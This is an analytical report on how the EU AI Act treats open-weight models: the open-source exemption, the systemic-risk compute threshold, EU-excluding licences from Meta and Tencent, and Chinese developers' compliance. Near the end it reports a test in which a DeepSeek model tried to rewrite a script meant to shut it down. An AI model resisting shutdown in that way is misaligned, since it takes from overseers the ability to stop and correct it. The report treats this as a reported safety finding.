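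Article 2(12) contains another open-source exemption from the Act, which a developer could easily misread as covering models. It covers only AI systems. A system is a working application, such as a chatbot with its interface, while a file of weights is only a model. A free spam filter could qualify, but a system loses the exemption if it is high-risk, if the Act bans it, or if the Act's transparency duties apply to it, as they do to most chatbots and image generators.

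### Why the largest models lose the exemption

The AI Act imposes fewer obligations on open-source developers, partly because they have already made their models open to inspection. The European Commission explains that an open licence is not enough to exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine a model but does not establish whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Somebody has to test for such capabilities, preferably before release, because the developer cannot recall copies afterwards.

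The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the line for general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V3 shows how capable a model can be while staying under it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 with 671 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that a selector inside it activates only some groups of weights for each token, about 37 billion weights in all. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

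6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or a third of the threshold.

The result depends on using 37 billion weights rather than all 671 billion. The guidelines define P as the total number of weights, but they offer that formula for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Their general method is to count the operations the computer performs. Putting all 671 billion weights into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold, but most of those operations never took place.

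The calculation covers only the main training run. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, but not safety tests or failed experiments. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use twice as much computation on these additional activities as on the main run. A developer that trains a small model on a much larger model's answers must count the computation used to produce those answers, unless it publishes them, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Small open models can therefore gain some of the abilities of much larger ones and stay below the threshold.

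Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, is above the threshold. Meta trained the dense model's 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It has fewer weights than DeepSeek-V3 but took more than eleven times as much computation to train. Newer models are getting closer to the threshold as developers train on more text. A model built like DeepSeek-V3 would cross it at about 45 trillion tokens, three times what DeepSeek used. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models, open and closed, could pass the threshold within months.

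The Commission can extend these duties to a model below the threshold by designating it as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Under one criterion in the Act's Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion suits open-weight models poorly because a business can download one and run it for years without registering with anyone. To designate DeepSeek-V3 or one of its successors, the Commission would probably have to rely on test results instead.

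A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold, but it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission treats them as ways to reduce a risk that still exists. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so a developer whose open model trails the leading closed ones by several months may have a reasonable case, even if its training compute is several times the 10^25 threshold.

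If the presumption stands, Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack and test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. Some of these duties make little sense after the model is released. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists preventing theft as one purpose of the cybersecurity duty, but anyone can already download the model. The developer must also keep reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, though it cannot fix copies on other people's computers. Testing and safety training before release are more useful and can benefit people outside Europe, though others can later remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

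Governments have argued over the threshold since before the duties began. France and Germany wanted to raise it to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can raise it without new legislation, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported. By April it had not committed to a change, and the July amendments left the threshold at 10^25. A higher threshold would return more open-source models to the exemption. Their developers would have less reason to avoid Europe, but they would also have fewer EU duties whose effects could spread beyond it.

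### How a developer can leave Europe out

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that earns nothing in Europe may prefer to have no duties there, but it cannot avoid them just by not offering its model there. Suppose the Toronto laboratory gives its model only to a company in Brazil, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Portugal. When the app goes on sale, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market too and treats the laboratory as its provider, even if the laboratory has never heard of the app. This is meant to ensure that every general-purpose model in use in the EU has a provider responsible for it.

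The laboratory can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use, including use inside products meant for Europe. If the Brazilian company sells its app in Portugal anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as of the app. The guidelines describe only a company that receives the model outside the EU, but a business in Munich that downloads an excluded model and builds it into its own product would presumably be in the same position.

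The guidelines do not settle how clear the exclusion must be, including whether a sentence in the licence is enough if the download page stays open to European visitors. The laboratory could argue that it does not supply the EU market with a file that it forbids Europeans to use. The Commission could reply that providing a working download link still counts as supply. Blocking European visitors as well would strengthen the laboratory's position.

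The exclusion also does not protect a developer that uses the same model to serve Europeans itself. If the laboratory opened a chatbot to users in Spain, it would place the underlying model on the market, regardless of the licence terms for others. Even a model that a company never releases to the public can count as placed on the market if the company relies on it for work essential to its services or for decisions that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

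A developer cannot combine the exclusion with the open-source exemption either. A licence that forbids Europeans to use a model is not open-source in the Act's sense, because it does not let everyone use the model freely. If the Commission found the exclusion unclear, or the developer started selling to Europeans, the developer would owe the full set of duties instead of the reduced one.

The Brazilian company would be in a worse position. As the model's provider, it would have to document how the laboratory trained the model, adopt a copyright policy, and summarise training data it had never seen. Companies that become providers by modifying a model have to account only for their own changes, but the guidelines don't limit the duties of a company that takes an excluded model to Europe in this way. The open-source exemption would not help, because the laboratory's licence does not qualify.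 If training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the company would apparently have to test it for systemic risk too. It would also breach the licence, so the laboratory could sue.

Most established businesses would choose another model, so the exclusion is likely to keep a model out of products sold openly in Europe. The Act places no duties on someone who runs an excluded model at home for personal use, although that person may still be breaking the licence.

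The exclusion rule matters for the Brussels Effect mainly because it makes withdrawing from the EU fairly safe. In the earlier invented example, the developer with little to gain in Europe did best by withdrawing. Without the rule, a stranger's app might still have made the developer a provider in the EU, and it would have had to comply or risk enforcement.

The EU can still hold responsible the company that brings the model to Europe, which has European sales to lose. But that company did not train the model and cannot change what went into it. Such customers could bring the developer under EU rules only if their business were valuable enough to persuade it to drop the exclusion and comply. A large cloud provider might be that valuable, but a start-up in Brazil is unlikely to be.

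The Act gives developers of the most powerful open-weight models the strongest reason to exclude Europe, unless they also have a European business to protect. If a model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, its open-source developer only has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and avoiding those duties may not be worth losing European users. Above that threshold, the developer faces every duty in the table.

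## Licences that exclude the EU: Meta's Llama and Tencent's Hunyuan

Meta began keeping open-weight models from Europeans in 2024, a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, was doing the same by January 2025. Both companies added a clause to the licence rather than making a European version of the model. Both have since released other models under licences with no territorial limit.

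### Meta's announcement and the Llama 3.2 clause

Llama was Meta's family of open-weight models. In July 2024, Meta was preparing multimodal versions, which take images as well as text, for use in products such as its Ray-Ban glasses. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta intended to release these models within months but not in the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta promised that it would still release a larger text-only model there. Apple had said a month earlier that it would hold back its new AI features from Europe, so companies that publish weights were not the only ones withholding AI products.

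The multimodal models came out that September as part of Llama 3.2. Meta's use policy withheld the rights to them from anyone living in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there, as Durner recorded at the time in a blog post, *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. Durner also recorded a notice on the models' Hugging Face pages saying that Meta had disallowed downloads from the EU. Europeans could still download the two small text-only models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

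Meta repeated the clause in Llama 3.3, where it had no effect because the model handled only text, and again, with almost the same wording, in Llama 4 in April 2025. In Llama 3.2, the clause had covered only the image models, so European developers could still use the rest. It covered the whole of the first Llama 4 release because both models, Scout and Maverick, were multimodal.

### Whom the clause binds

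Meta's clause applies to people who live in the EU and companies that have their main office there, wherever the model runs. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* exempts end users of products that contain the model.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the licence applies in less obvious cases. A developer who lives in Berlin and works for an American company may use Llama 4 at work, because the company holds the licence, but not for her own projects. An American subsidiary of a German group may use the model if the German parent takes no part in developing or distributing the result. An American company may also build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Spain. Researchers and public bodies whose use the licence prohibits can ask Meta for permission, and Meta considers each request case by case.

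The exclusion therefore burdens European developers, while European consumers hardly notice it. A start-up in Madrid has no right to build a photo app on Llama 4, but one in Austin may build the app and sell it in Madrid. In 2024 Axios expected that the exclusion might also keep outside companies from selling such products in Europe, but Meta chose to allow those sales.

That choice makes the clause a poor way to avoid the AI Act, because the Commission expects an exclusion to cover products meant for Europe as well. Once the Austin company sold its app in Madrid, the Commission would treat Meta as the provider of a model on the EU market. Meta could not have drafted the clause to fit guidelines that the Commission published ten months later, but a company that mainly wanted to stay outside the Act would probably have started by forbidding sales to Europeans.

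### Why Meta left Europe out

In its 2024 statement, Meta blamed the regulatory environment without naming a law. A similar statement appeared in heise online's *Meta*, which said it was unclear whether the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms) or something else led to the decision.

Axios was more definite, reporting that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. In May 2024 Meta had announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it said it had sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications on how to opt out. In June regulators ordered it to pause training on EU data, then sent it dozens of questions. A Meta representative complained that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. The company also argued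 that its products needed European data to reflect the region's terminology and culture.

Meta planned to release the multimodal model in Britain because it saw less uncertainty there, although Britain's privacy law is almost the same as the EU's. So the text of the law cannot have been the whole obstacle, and how regulators handled it must have mattered too.

The privacy explanation is still incomplete. An order to stop training on European posts limits what Meta may put into a model, but it is no obvious reason to stop a company in Munich from downloading the finished file. Meta may have thought that a model trained on photographs would attract more complaints than one trained on text, or hoped that European companies would press the regulators on its behalf, but both explanations are guesses.

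By the time of Llama 4, the reported reason had changed. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* attributed the exclusion to what Meta called "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. This is plausible, since the Act's duties would take effect in four months and the Commission had not finished its guidelines. But Meta had carried the clause over from 2024, when the dispute was about privacy. Either its reasons had changed since then, or it had several from the start.

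The privacy dispute may also have affected Meta's models outside Europe. If Meta left Europeans' posts out of its training data after the order, the models it trained during the pause lack those posts wherever the weights are used. But the order protected only Europeans, so an Indonesian whose Facebook posts went into the training data gained nothing from it.

### What Meta releases now

In April 2026 Meta did not offer its newest model, Muse Spark, for download anywhere. It was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that reads images and video. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says the licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone in any country use, change and sell the software.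 NVIDIA's trial page, *Muse Glimmer*, lists the deployment geography as global.

Meta had resumed training on European data in 2025, which removed one obstacle from the original dispute. Competition probably mattered as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay alongside Muse Glimmer arguing that American open models should challenge those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. A company with that aim has little reason to exclude European developers, who would then use the Chinese models.

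The position is less clear for Muse Spark Open, a much larger multimodal model that Meta released on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free. The announcement mentions no European exclusion, and Nebius, one of the companies hosting the model, is Dutch. Under the old Llama clause, a Dutch company would have had no rights to a multimodal model. But Meta has committed up to $27 billion to Nebius and could have given it separate permission, so Nebius's hosting does not settle what other European companies may do.

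Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, connects Meta's new policy with the AI Act. Meta publishes some models and keeps its best ones closed, and the Act's open-source exemption likewise stops at the most capable models. The comparison suits Muse Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open. A licence that is free for many developers, but not all, would probably fail the Commission's test for open source. Muse Spark Open may also be near the systemic-risk threshold. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, so the main training run would reach 10^25 operations at

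10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4.0 × 10^13

or about 40 trillion tokens. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave safety and capabilities as the reasons for generally keeping the most powerful models closed. He did not cite European law.

The old clause still applies to the Llama models. Meta's help page lists the EU restrictions for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 on the same site that offers Muse Glimmer. A company in Munich can therefore build a product on Muse Glimmer, released in 2026, but has no right to use the image models that Meta published two years earlier.

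### Tencent's territorial licence

Tencent called its models Hunyuan and later shortened the name to Hy. In the January 2025 licence for Hunyuan3D 2.0, which generates three-dimensional objects, Tencent (2025) stated in capital letters that the agreement did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The company may have started limiting where its models could be used before then. The use policy for a later model is dated 5 November 2024, and the first use it forbids is any outside the licensed territory.

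The September 2025 licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator, grants rights only within a "Territory", defined as the whole world except those three places (Tencent, 2025). Nobody may use, copy, change or distribute the model outside the Territory. Anyone who passes the model on must include the agreement and bind the recipient to the same rules of use.

The ban also covers what the model produces. An advertising agency in São Paulo that makes a poster with HunyuanImage 3.0 may not display it in Lisbon. Tencent claims no rights in the pictures in its licence, so as far as Tencent is concerned, the agency would own the poster. Displaying it in Lisbon would still breach the licence.

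Meta's clause follows the person or company, while Tencent's follows the place of use, which leads to different answers in several ordinary situations.

| Situation | Llama 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A Munich company runs the model in its own office | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A Munich company runs the model in Canada | Not allowed | Allowed, but it may not use the results in the EU |
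| A Texas company runs the model in its Berlin office | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A Texas company sells an app built on the model in Spain | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A customer in Spain uses that app | Allowed | Not allowed |

Tencent's clause comes much closer to what the Commission asks of a developer that wants to stay off the EU market, because it rules out European products as well as European developers. But the AI Act cannot fully explain Tencent's exclusions, because the licence also excludes South Korea and Britain, where the Act does not apply except to British companies that sell into the EU. South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, while Britain had no comparable statute. All three places have strict privacy laws, but so does Japan, which Tencent left inside the Territory. Tencent gives no reason in the licence.

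### How well a clause holds

Meta's download block and its licence clause exclude slightly different people. The notice on Hugging Face concerned downloads from the EU, while the clause depends on where someone lives. A resident of Spain could download the model while on holiday in Canada but would still have no right to use it. A Texas company's developer in Berlin has the right to use the model at work, but the block could still stop her from downloading it. She or anyone else in Berlin could avoid the block by asking someone abroad to send the file.

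Copies on other pages are harder to control. A developer outside the EU may modify a Llama model and publish the result, provided she includes the licence. Unless she blocks downloads from the EU, Europeans can download her version, which may be almost identical to the original, even though they have no permission to use it. The number of Europeans who have done this is unknown.

Meta would struggle to find out if a European company ignored Llama's territorial clause. It says on its help page that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it. It would most likely catch a company through the company's own publicity, because anyone who builds a product on Llama has to display the words "Built with Llama". A European start-up that ignored the territorial clause but obeyed this one would publicly show that it was using the model.

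Established businesses still have good reasons to respect such a clause. Their customers and investors ask what software they depend on, and few would accept a product whose central component is unlicensed. A hobbyist in Lyon has much less to fear. Under Tencent's licence, disputes go to the courts of Hong Kong, so the company would have to sue there over a model it distributes for free. Suing someone who took a reposted copy and never agreed to the licence would be even harder, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

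An exclusion clause may be enough for the developer even if the model still reaches users in the EU, because the clause takes almost no effort to write. The developer can also add it without changing the model's weights. For a designer in Jakarta who downloaded HunyuanImage 3.0 in 2025, the EU exclusion added no safeguard and only banned her from showing in Europe the pictures she made with the model.

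### Tencent drops the exclusion

On 23 April 2026 Tencent published a preview of Hy3, a language model with 295 billion weights, under its own Hy Community License. According to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, geographical restrictions in the preview's terms hindered its adoption. But Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, recalls that by late May the preview was far ahead of every other model in the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

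Tencent released the full Hy3 on 6 July under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limit. It had already begun to change its policy with its translation model, as AI-Radar reported in *Tencent Hy-MT2 Moves to Apache License 2.0*.

Tencent has not publicly explained either the exclusion or its removal in any detail. In an August announcement about Hy3, Tencent (2026) attributed the Apache licence to its "commitment to model openness" and did not mention the earlier restrictions. When Tencent launched the preview, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, had said that the company wanted feedback from users and the wider community (Tencent, 2026). On Tencent's Hugging Face page for the full model, a European user thanked the company for listening and for "removing the EU license blocks", and another user agreed. Their comments are some evidence that the old clause had deterred people, but Tencent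 did not reply, and two comments are not enough to establish that complaints caused the change.

Competition is a better explanation, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were already publishing strong models under licences that Europeans could use. European companies that could not lawfully use Hunyuan could choose one of those models instead with little disadvantage, and Tencent would lose possible customers.

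Tencent also had more to sell by then. In its August announcement, it promoted a workplace assistant called WorkBuddy, free to users worldwide until the end of the month, and a cloud service through which companies pay to use Hy3. It listed Europe among the regions where its cloud business operates. It also said that Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce company, would help make Hy3 available, although Tencent's earlier licences had excluded South Korea. A licence that forbids people in a region to try a model makes it harder for the developer to sell hosting there.

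Clearer law is a weaker explanation for Tencent's change of policy. The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, but Tencent still excluded the EU from HunyuanImage 3.0 two months later. It then dropped the exclusion for Hy3 less than a month before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. A company mainly afraid of European enforcement is unlikely to have chosen that moment. Clearer guidance from Brussels also wouldn't explain why Tencent stopped excluding Britain and South Korea.

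However, the law may have influenced Tencent's choice of licence. If Tencent had kept the HunyuanImage terms and deleted only the territorial limit, companies with more than 100 million monthly users would still have needed its permission, so the licence would have failed the Commission's open-source test. Tencent would then have had to meet the full set of duties. Releasing the model under Apache 2.0 reduces those duties, as long as the model poses no systemic risk.

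Hy3 is probably below the systemic-risk threshold. It uses 21 billion weights for each token, so its main training run would have needed about 79 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is more than twice the 36 trillion in the Commission's example of a small, heavily trained model. Unless later training took Hy3 over the threshold or the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, Apache 2.0 looks like the easiest lawful way for Tencent to return to the European market.

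### Available in Europe, but not visibly compliant

If Hy3 qualifies for the open-source exemption, Tencent doesn't need an EU representative for it, so the absence of one would prove nothing. Tencent must still have a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data from the day of release.

Neither Tencent's August announcement nor the preview's Hugging Face page mentions a copyright policy or a training-data summary, though the page does give the model's number of layers, benchmark scores and fine-tuning instructions. Tencent may have published a summary elsewhere. A novelist in Dublin could not learn from these documents whether Tencent had trained Hy3 on her books.

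There is also little sign that Tencent altered the model for Europe. VentureBeat reported that the full version kept the preview's architecture, and the release note that Willison quotes attributes the improvement to more training after the main run, with better data. Tencent said this training was meant to make Hy3 more useful and did not mention European law. Changing the licence was enough to make the model available to Europeans.

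With the EU exclusion gone, a developer in Jakarta can sell a product built on Hy3 in Europe as well as at home. She would benefit from the EU's rules themselves only if Tencent published the training summary or left out of its training data any works whose owners had opted out.

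## Chinese models released to everyone, and the first enforcement requests

While Tencent was still excluding Europe, other Chinese developers were publishing models that Europeans could use. The best known of these developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). A company in Munich gets the same weights from them, on the same terms, as a company in Jakarta.

Chinese developers that offer models in Europe take on duties under the AI Act that Tencent could probably have avoided under its old licence. They have no European headquarters for regulators to search, and they can't recall weights they have already published. If EU rules still change how these developers behave, the Brussels Effect is stronger than one would expect for models that anyone can copy.

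### Licences without borders

DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similar Apache 2.0 licence in April 2025, and Zhipu chose the MIT licence for GLM-4.5 that July. The same month, Moonshot added a sentence to the MIT licence for Kimi K2, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Commission lets open-source developers ask for credit, so Kimi K2 probably still counts as open source under the Act.

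These companies also restrict access to some of their models. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, one of its largest models, closed. In November 2026, two US House committees, including the Committee on Homeland Security, reported that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Licences with this requirement fail the Commission's open-source test.

### Why companies choose Chinese models

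The two House committees had spent seven months asking American companies about Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and they read the companies' internal evaluations. They concluded that businesses from start-ups to the largest corporations were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

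The investigation had a political purpose from the start. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quoted a complaint about "Chinese Communist AI models". The final report compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and urges Congress to build an American alternative. Its account of Beijing's motives needs more caution than its account of why companies switched, which draws on the companies' own documents.

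The committees also found that much American use is hard to track. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes one reason. In March 2026 Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Within hours, an outside programmer noticed the Kimi name in the software's responses, and one of Cursor's founders admitted that the company should have disclosed it. A programmer in Lyon could have been using a Chinese model that week without knowing. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about this kind of unwitting use.

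In Europe too, the available figures describe single companies. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Lindy, a San Francisco company that makes AI assistants, saved about 95 per cent by replacing Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek-V4. The typical saving is probably smaller, because companies that save a lot are more likely to talk about it. Siemens has built Qwen into software for managing industrial products. These examples do not show what share of European companies use Chinese models. Download counts would not show it either, since one download may serve one hobbyist or ten thousand employees.

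European companies also want a model that no foreign government can switch off. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. French president Emmanuel Macron warned at that month's G7 summit that Washington could cut off access overnight. In August the economist Alicia García Herrero, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wrote that Chinese open models had never been more attractive to Europe, but she thought depending on them would be a mistake. Beijing is considering its own limits on exports of advanced models.

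A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can go on using them whatever the US or Chinese government decides, and even if the EU orders the developer to withdraw the model. Some of the demand for these models therefore comes from the same property that makes them hard to regulate. In these accounts, nobody chose a Chinese model because it complied with the AI Act. Customers who care only about price and control give the developer no commercial reason to comply.

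### What the developers have published for Europe

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content, whatever the model's licence. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin look for these summaries and grade them. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent (for Hy3). It listed none for Qwen, Kimi or GLM.

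| Model family | Developer | Licence | Summary listed by AIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | MIT | Yes, for DeepSeek-V4 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 | No |
| Kimi | Moonshot | MIT with a credit clause for Kimi K2 | No |
| GLM | Zhipu | MIT for GLM-4.5 | No |

The three families without a known summary are not among the 46 models that AIAL has marked as missing one, but AIAL calls that list preliminary. Companies also put summaries on obscure pages, so Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu may have published one that AIAL has not found. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries. Newer models such as Kimi K2.5 have no such grace period.

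AIAL gave DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Of the 64 summaries it had graded, only those from Midjourney and for Phi-4, an older Microsoft model, scored lower on transparency. Chinese developers are behind on these summaries, but much of the industry also does them badly. American companies did little better on usefulness, where OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also got a D+, and AIAL's list of missing summaries includes models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

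A writer may learn little even from a published summary. In August AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it collected, although the Commission asks for domains in its template. Many said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires data. It quotes DeepSeek's statement that the base version of DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on "plain web pages and e-books". The novelist in Dublin can learn from this that her books could be in the training data, but not whether they are.

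Outsiders know even less about copyright policies, because the Act requires a developer to have one but not to publish it. A website can opt out of AI training through robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors may collect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the status of other opt-out signals as unsettled. DeepSeek lets people who use its chatbot opt out of training on their conversations, but this doesn't help novelists who have never used it.

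The summary template also has a line for the developer's EU representative. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names a firm in Tallinn and gives the date the model entered the European market. Without summaries from Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu, readers can't check there whether these companies have a representative. The companies don't need one for a model that qualifies as open source and poses no systemic risk.

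Moonshot may soon need one, if it doesn't already. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its 1,000 billion weights for each token. If the new model uses the same share, about 96 billion, its main training run would reach the systemic-risk threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 96 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

or about 17 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so a newer model could easily pass the threshold. The open-source exemption would then no longer apply.

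*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that when publishers mention the AI Act on their Hugging Face model pages, they often claim in a sentence or two to comply, or say that users are responsible for compliance. They rarely explain how they comply. Some may be relying on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions.

DeepSeek's summary is still a small de facto Brussels Effect, because the company wrote a document that European law requires and people outside the EU can read it too. But a summary is one of the least demanding things the Act could have required, and nothing in it shows that DeepSeek changed what it trained on.

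### Rules that travel inside the weights

Some Chinese government rules reach foreign users through these models. China requires chatbots offered to its public to respect official limits on political content, and developers train models to follow those limits. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) tested such models, and its report *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on them struggled to remove the official guidance. Europeans could therefore come across Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from.

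A European rule about training could spread in the same way, but China has more leverage over Chinese developers because they are subject to its law and depend on its market. The EU has to rely on whatever business those developers want in Europe.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's capacity for cyberattacks before release, as fears of AI-assisted hacking grew. If the change works, it protects people outside the EU as well as inside it, though EU rules may have played no part in the decision. Others may also be able to reverse the change. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

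DeepSeek has gone further on paper, publishing a policy on 3 December 2026 on "systemic risk", a term used in the AI Act. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The four risks in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models are almost the same, but they also include radiological and nuclear weapons.

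Under the policy, DeepSeek classifies each unreleased model by comparing it with models already available. If the model is weaker than the best open model in a given area of risk, DeepSeek can release it after ordinary safety checks. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and may invite outside experts.

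DeepSeek also promises to test models without the filters on its online service, since people who download the weights don't get those filters. According to ChinaTechNews, about a week before the policy appeared, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them.

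The policy's vocabulary suggests that DeepSeek considered European rules when writing it, but there may have been other influences. The policy takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the shutdown test had just given DeepSeek a reason to respond in public. Whatever prompted the policy, DeepSeek decides once for all countries whether to publish a model's weights, so if it withholds a model, nobody anywhere can download it.

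The standard can also loosen without anyone changing the policy. As other companies publish stronger open models, a capability that needs special approval today will fall into the lowest tier.

### What Italy could reach in 2025

European authorities first acted against DeepSeek over privacy. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they kept it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

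DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the model behind the chatbot's sudden popularity, ten days before the order. An engineer in Milan could run R1 on her own computer without sending any data to China. Microsoft had also begun to offer R1 through its cloud service, Azure. The order covered how two companies handled people's data, so it gave the Garante no power over the engineer or Microsoft.

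Caroli, in *DeepSeek*, expected a European restriction to apply to anyone who provided the model, including Microsoft. That would make sense if the objection concerned the model itself. For example, if an authority found that DeepSeek had unlawfully used Europeans' personal data to train R1, every copy would come from that training. The EU's data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that unlawful training could affect whether another company may lawfully use the model. But storing chat records in China is a fault in DeepSeek's service, and Microsoft avoids it by keeping the records elsewhere.

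The Italian action did not change the model for users outside Italy. The legal study *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) concluded that Western regulators had protected their citizens from a service with serious compliance failings, but that Europe might become more dependent on American AI companies as a result. That shift would help regulators in one way, because an authority that objects to how Microsoft runs R1 can fine the company, which has offices, contracts and money in Europe.

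### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the Garante used, and the Commission has been able to use them on model providers since 2 August 2026. It starts by asking for documents and information. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

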